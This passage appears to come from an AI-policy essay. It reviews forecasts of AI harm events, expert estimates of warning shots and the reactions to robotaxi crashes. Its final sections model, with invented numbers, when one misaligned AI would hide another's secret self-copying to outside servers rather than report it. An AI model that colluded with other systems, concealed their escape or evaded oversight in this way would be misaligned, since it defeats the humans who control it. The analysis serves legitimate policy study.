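A larger and more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, supports the same conclusion. Its panel of experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and members of the public responded between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack.

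| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| If it happens, it happens by 2031 | 25% | 25% |
| The US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying the expert figures in the first two rows gives about a 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031, much lower than the 50% chance of a government restriction by 2030. Medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, but most of the expected restrictions must come in futures with no such event. Forecasters who expected early action cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and the powers the EU's AI Office gained in August 2026. Those who expected later action thought companies' own restraint would replace government orders.

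Neither group had to say how widely a restriction would apply. A ban on one company's model would be enough to settle the question. The June directive against Anthropic did not count because the models were already public.

Two commenters on So8res's post estimated the chance that a warning shot would save humanity from catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the steps involved. Thomas Larsen gave under 10% to a warning shot happening, 80% to society then moving resources to safety, and 70% to this being enough, for a total of at most 5.6%. Eli Lifland gave 75% to a warning shot happening, but only 50% to the AI safety community having a good plan, 35% to its having the influence to carry the plan out, and 5% to the plan tipping the balance, for a total of 0.66%.

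These are rough personal guesses, and the gap between under 10% and 75% suggests the two men had different events in mind. They were also estimating whether a reaction would be enough, and one that spread to every lab could still fail to help.

Larsen expected researchers at the labs to change their minds more readily than governments. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both safety researchers at AI labs, made the same point in separate comments. Events in 2026 partly support them, because OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic searched its old test runs. Larsen also predicted that a warning shot would lead OpenAI to move most of its resources into making AI safe. OpenAI has since announced pauses and a rewrite of its safety rules, but no shift on that scale.

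### Two accidents with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars provide evidence of reactions to more serious harm. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended its self-driving programme across the country, and Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended it in the state. In May Uber announced the end of its Arizona programme and dismissed 300 test drivers (Pullen, 2018, *Uber's Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*).

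Some other companies reacted within days.

| Company | Reaction in March 2018 | Connection to Uber's car |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Paused hands-off tests on US public roads | None reported |
| Nvidia | Suspended its tests | Supplied chips to Uber |
| nuTonomy | Received a request from Boston officials to suspend its tests | None reported |
| Hyundai | An executive promised more caution | None reported |
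| BMW | Said the crash would not affect its project | None reported |
| Nissan | Made no comment | None reported |

The Drive's *Nvidia Suspends Self-Driving Car Tests in Response to Uber Crash* covers Nvidia, nuTonomy and Hyundai, and *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death* (2018), an AFP report, gives the positions of BMW and Nissan. Boston officials asked a company to stop testing because another company's car had killed someone in another state, which is the clearest example of official spillover in this history.

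Toyota gave an unusual reason for pausing. Its spokesman told The Japan Times (2018) that the crash might have "an emotional effect on our test drivers", and the company would not speculate about the cause of the crash. Toyota changed its behaviour because of a rival's accident without suggesting that its own cars had the same fault. By contrast, Nvidia had reason to check whether its chips, which were in Uber's cars, had played a part.

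The second accident led to a much narrower reaction. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over the pedestrian. It then tried to pull over, dragging them about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour, according to Fortune (2023).

On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. Electrek reported that the DMV listed four violations, which concerned safety and misrepresenting facts to the agency. KQED reported that Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision. Days later Cruise grounded its whole fleet. Federal regulators were also investigating the company.

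California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) names only Cruise, so it did not apply to Waymo, Cruise's main rival. Two months earlier, another state agency had allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco, and Waymo kept that permission. The Truth About Cars' *California DMV Suspends Cruise Driverless Vehicle Permits* called the suspension a major victory for Waymo, which was now the only company that could legally offer robotaxis in the state.

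There are several possible reasons for the difference. Herzberg died, whereas the San Francisco pedestrian, whom a human driver hit first, survived with serious injuries. In 2018 other companies were still testing, so a pause cost them little revenue. By 2023 Waymo ran a paid service and had a driving record that regulators could examine. California also issues permits to each company separately, and its case against Cruise rested partly on what Cruise had told the agency. We can't tell from two accidents which of these mattered most.

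AI companies in 2026 look more like the robotaxi companies of 2023, because they have paying customers and would lose a lot from a pause. That makes a reaction limited to the developer at fault more likely. But regulators could let Waymo keep operating because they could watch how its cars drove, and a misaligned system's aims might not show in its behaviour.

### Hiding a misaligned system or reporting it

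According to the shared-interest argument, broad restrictions give misaligned systems a reason to side with one another. A hypothetical example, with invented numbers, shows when this is true and when it is not.

Suppose that A, a misaligned system, is secretly copying itself to servers outside its developer's control. B, a misaligned system from another developer, finds out. B's only concern is to avoid restrictions. Let q be the chance that humans restrict B if they catch A and B has told them nothing. B has three options:

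- **Stay silent.** Humans catch A half the time without any help, so B's risk is half of q.
- **Hide A.** With B's help, the chance that humans catch A falls to 20%. But if they do, they also discover what B did and restrict it for certain, so B's risk is 20% whatever q is.
- **Report A.** Humans catch A for certain, but they restrict B with a smaller probability than q, because it helped them.

| q | Risk after reporting | Risk if silent | Risk if hiding A | Best option for B |
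|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 20% | Stay silent |
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 20% | Report A |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 20% | Hide A |
| 60% | 25% | 30% | 20% | Hide A |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 20% | Report A |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 20% | Hide A |
| 100% | 15% | 50% | 20% | Report A |

If humans offer B nothing for reporting A, B's best choice depends only on q. When q is below 40%, B does best to stay silent, because hiding A exposes it to a risk it would otherwise avoid. When q is above 40%, B does better to hide A, since humans would probably restrict B anyway if they caught A. The shared-interest argument describes this second case, which requires quite a high q.

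A reward for reporting can reverse the result at any value of q if it is large enough. When q is 60%, cutting B's risk to 25% isn't enough. Reporting makes A's exposure certain, whereas silence and concealment both leave a good chance that nobody finds out. B reports A only if that cuts its own risk below both 20% and half of q.

If humans are better at detecting misbehaviour, a smaller reward is enough to make B report A. Suppose humans would catch A 90% of the time if B stayed silent and 80% of the time if B helped to hide it. With q at 60% and a risk of 50% after reporting, B faces a 54% risk if it stays silent, 80% if it hides A and 50% if it reports A. Reporting is now its best option, although the reward is only ten percentage points.

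B may also have reason to fear A, because their aims differ and A could turn on a competitor if it escaped human control. If we return to the original detection rates and assume that A shuts B down half the time when humans don't catch A, then in the third row of the table B's risk of losing its freedom is 55% if it stays silent, 60% if it hides A and 50% if it reports A. B therefore reports A for the same ten-point reward. B would have more reason to hide A if A promised it a share of whatever power A won, as in the bargain Carlsmith describes, and B believed the promise.

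The example leaves out the difficulty of getting B's report to officials. They have so far dealt with companies, so the report would probably reach them through B's developer. B would benefit only if the officials restricting it knew about the report and believed it. A reward for reporting would also give B a reason to accuse a competitor falsely, so humans would have to check each claim before honouring any promise. California's treatment of Cruise suggests that regulators can take a company's candour into account, although in that case they punished Cruise for lacking it.

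### What an AI system would expect

B acts on its own estimate of q, which could be far from the true value. This objection is theoretical, but it limits what we can learn about AI behaviour from the record. If q were 10% and B put it at 90%, then with no reward for reporting, B would hide A when it would have done better to stay silent. Measuring how humans react would not reveal the mistake.

B would form its estimate largely from training text, which includes years of news about Tay, Grok and the Hugging Face attack, as well as stories in which people destroy every machine after one rebels. Meta's Llama model could imitate Sydney after training on such text, but that doesn't show whether a model would also use the text to predict how humans would treat the model itself.

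A second objection is that the systems in the record never had to make B's choice. Tay and Sydney did not have plans that another company's chatbot could have exposed or concealed. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they all came from OpenAI and were working on the same test. These cases don't show whether systems with different developers and aims would cooperate, so the record is evidence almost entirely about the human half of the shared-interest argument.

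If systems from two developers did cooperate against humans, the authorities would also have direct evidence against both, and would restrict each for its own conduct, not through spillover. The more accurate the argument is about AI behaviour, the less past cases in which the other developers were not at fault would help to predict the official response.

Published histories of incidents could also affect later incidents, because future models will train on them, though this too is an inference. A history that overstates how widely humans retaliate would raise B's estimate of q and, on the numbers above, could give B a reason to hide A. One that accurately reports narrow reactions would lower that estimate. Writers shouldn't shade their findings to influence models, since governments rely on the same histories to decide how to respond, and a capable system could compare them with the original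 news reports.

Governments could influence B's estimate more directly by promising in advance to judge B on its own conduct and to reward it for reporting A. That promise would be hardest to keep immediately after a disaster. Participants in the 2023 workshop expected support to grow then for policies that had seemed too extreme, and a system that expected the same might not believe the promise.
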